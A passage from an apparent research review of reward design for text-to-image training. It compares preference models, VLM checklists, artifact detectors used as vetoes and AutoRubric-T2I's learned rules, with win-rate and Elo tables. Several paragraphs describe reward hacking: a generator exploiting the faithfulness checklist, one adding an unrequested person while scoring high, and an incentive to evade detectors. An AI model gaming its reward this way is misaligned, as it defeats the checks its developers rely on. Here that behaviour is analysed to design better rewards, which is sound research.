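$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constraint}},$$

where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. The three parts have equal weight.

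The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained version of FLUX.2-dev over the original on 1,000 prompts. In rows that include a preference model, the columns show which one the training used.

| Training rewards | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
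| Plus constraint questions on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Plus constraint questions on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, plus detectors as an extra reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| The same, plus detectors as vetoes on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| The same, plus detectors as vetoes where they apply | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the versions with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

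Using the detectors as vetoes beat using them as an extra reward by 10.9 points with the Arena model and 15.2 with PickScore. But the vetoes did no better than the same rewards without detectors. The result improved only when the weights of the generators trained with and without vetoes were averaged. The generator trained without vetoes won more often on composition, and the one trained with them won more often on faithfulness and clean text.

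The percentages are probably somewhat too high, since each comes from the best of five training stages, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, preference and faithfulness together scored 55.6% with the Arena model, and adding the constraint questions on strict prompts raised this only to 56.3%. The averaged generator reached 60.1%. All the runs used a single random seed.

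The strongest evidence comes from blind comparisons by ordinary users on Arena, where FLUX.2-dev rose from an Elo rating of 1,133 to 1,202. By the Elo formula, that 69-point gain means people would choose the new version over the original about 60% of the time. The version without vetoes reached 1,190, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224 without any detectors. The preference model learned from votes on the same site, so it may reflect these users' tastes better than other people's.

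### Checklists as objectives and as guards

These results support using checklists as guards more than as sole objectives. A checklist used as a guard only has to reject images with serious failures. Another score ranks the images that remain, so ties among the best ones do no harm and the checklist doesn't have to measure beauty. A sole objective would also have to rank the best images correctly, including those that pass every question.

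The faithfulness checklist, though, was both a guard and a reward in the sum, and the toy horse shows that training could still exploit it. Only the detectors acted purely as guards, and the experiments with them don't show that vetoes alone improve results overall.

A veto also leaves some incentive to evade the detector. If the generator produces garbled text that the detector misses, the image keeps its full preference reward, and training will make such text more common. The veto avoids rewarding dull images for being clean, but it can't penalize faults that the VLM misses or that nobody has written a question for. Because of this second gap, Ban and colleagues had to inspect failures before they could design the detectors. ArtifactReward, the question about visible artifacts, would be a candidate for another veto.

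In a best-of-N search, the closest equivalent would be to discard images that fail the guard and use a preference model to choose among the rest, much as Riise and colleagues did with a VLM and ImageReward. A larger pool would still contain more false passes. Nobody has tested the training study's exact combination of vetoes and rewards in a search.

### Questions learned from human choices

A checklist doesn't have to come from the prompt. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learned one list of general rules from 256 pairs of images in which people had preferred one. The method works in rounds:

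1. A VLM explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns the reasons into rules.
2. A second VLM checks every image against every rule, and the method records the probability of "yes".
3. A statistical model gives each rule a weight, dropping those that don't help to predict the human choices.
4. The first VLM studies pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly and proposes new rules.

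After ten rounds, the method keeps up to 20 rules. An image's score is the weighted sum

$$s(y, c) = \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\, P(\text{"Yes"} \mid y,\, c,\, \text{rule } j).$$

This is a Bradley–Terry preference model in which a short list of answers replaces the network's internal features. The method chooses the weights by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, which pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The final list keeps only rules with positive weights, so satisfying a rule never lowers an image's score.

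On MMRB2, a benchmark of expert choices between images, Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred image in 62.5% of cases when it judged with the rules. It reached 59.4% when it compared the images directly, the same as HPSv3, which was trained on over a million comparisons. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the rules 63.9%, so the rules had an advantage only on images unlike those HPSv3 was trained on.

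Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the rules as the only reward. The table shows the results for rules learned from HPSv3's data on two benchmarks that measure how well images follow instructions.

| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
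| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Learned rules | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training with HPSv3 raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, while training with the learned rules raised both. One prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps with HPSv3, the generator added an unrequested person and still received a high score. The generator trained on the rules drew only the hat and the snowball.

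A list of questions can therefore work as an objective without a separate preference model, at least for a few hundred steps. The likely difference from the faithfulness checklist is that human choices helped determine these rules and their weights, so the rules can cover qualities not specified in the prompt. The method needs 20 VLM calls per image, compared with one for a preference model.

In a test with 30 people and 20 prompts, participants choosing among four images picked the one from the generator trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The other three images came from the original generator, one trained on a preference model and one trained on rules from an earlier method. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% treats all the votes as independent, but with only 20 prompts the true uncertainty is larger. Training also stopped at 500 steps, half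 the length of the Arena-T2I Hard run in which HPSv3 reduced faithfulness, so the generator might have learned to exploit the learned rules too if training had continued.
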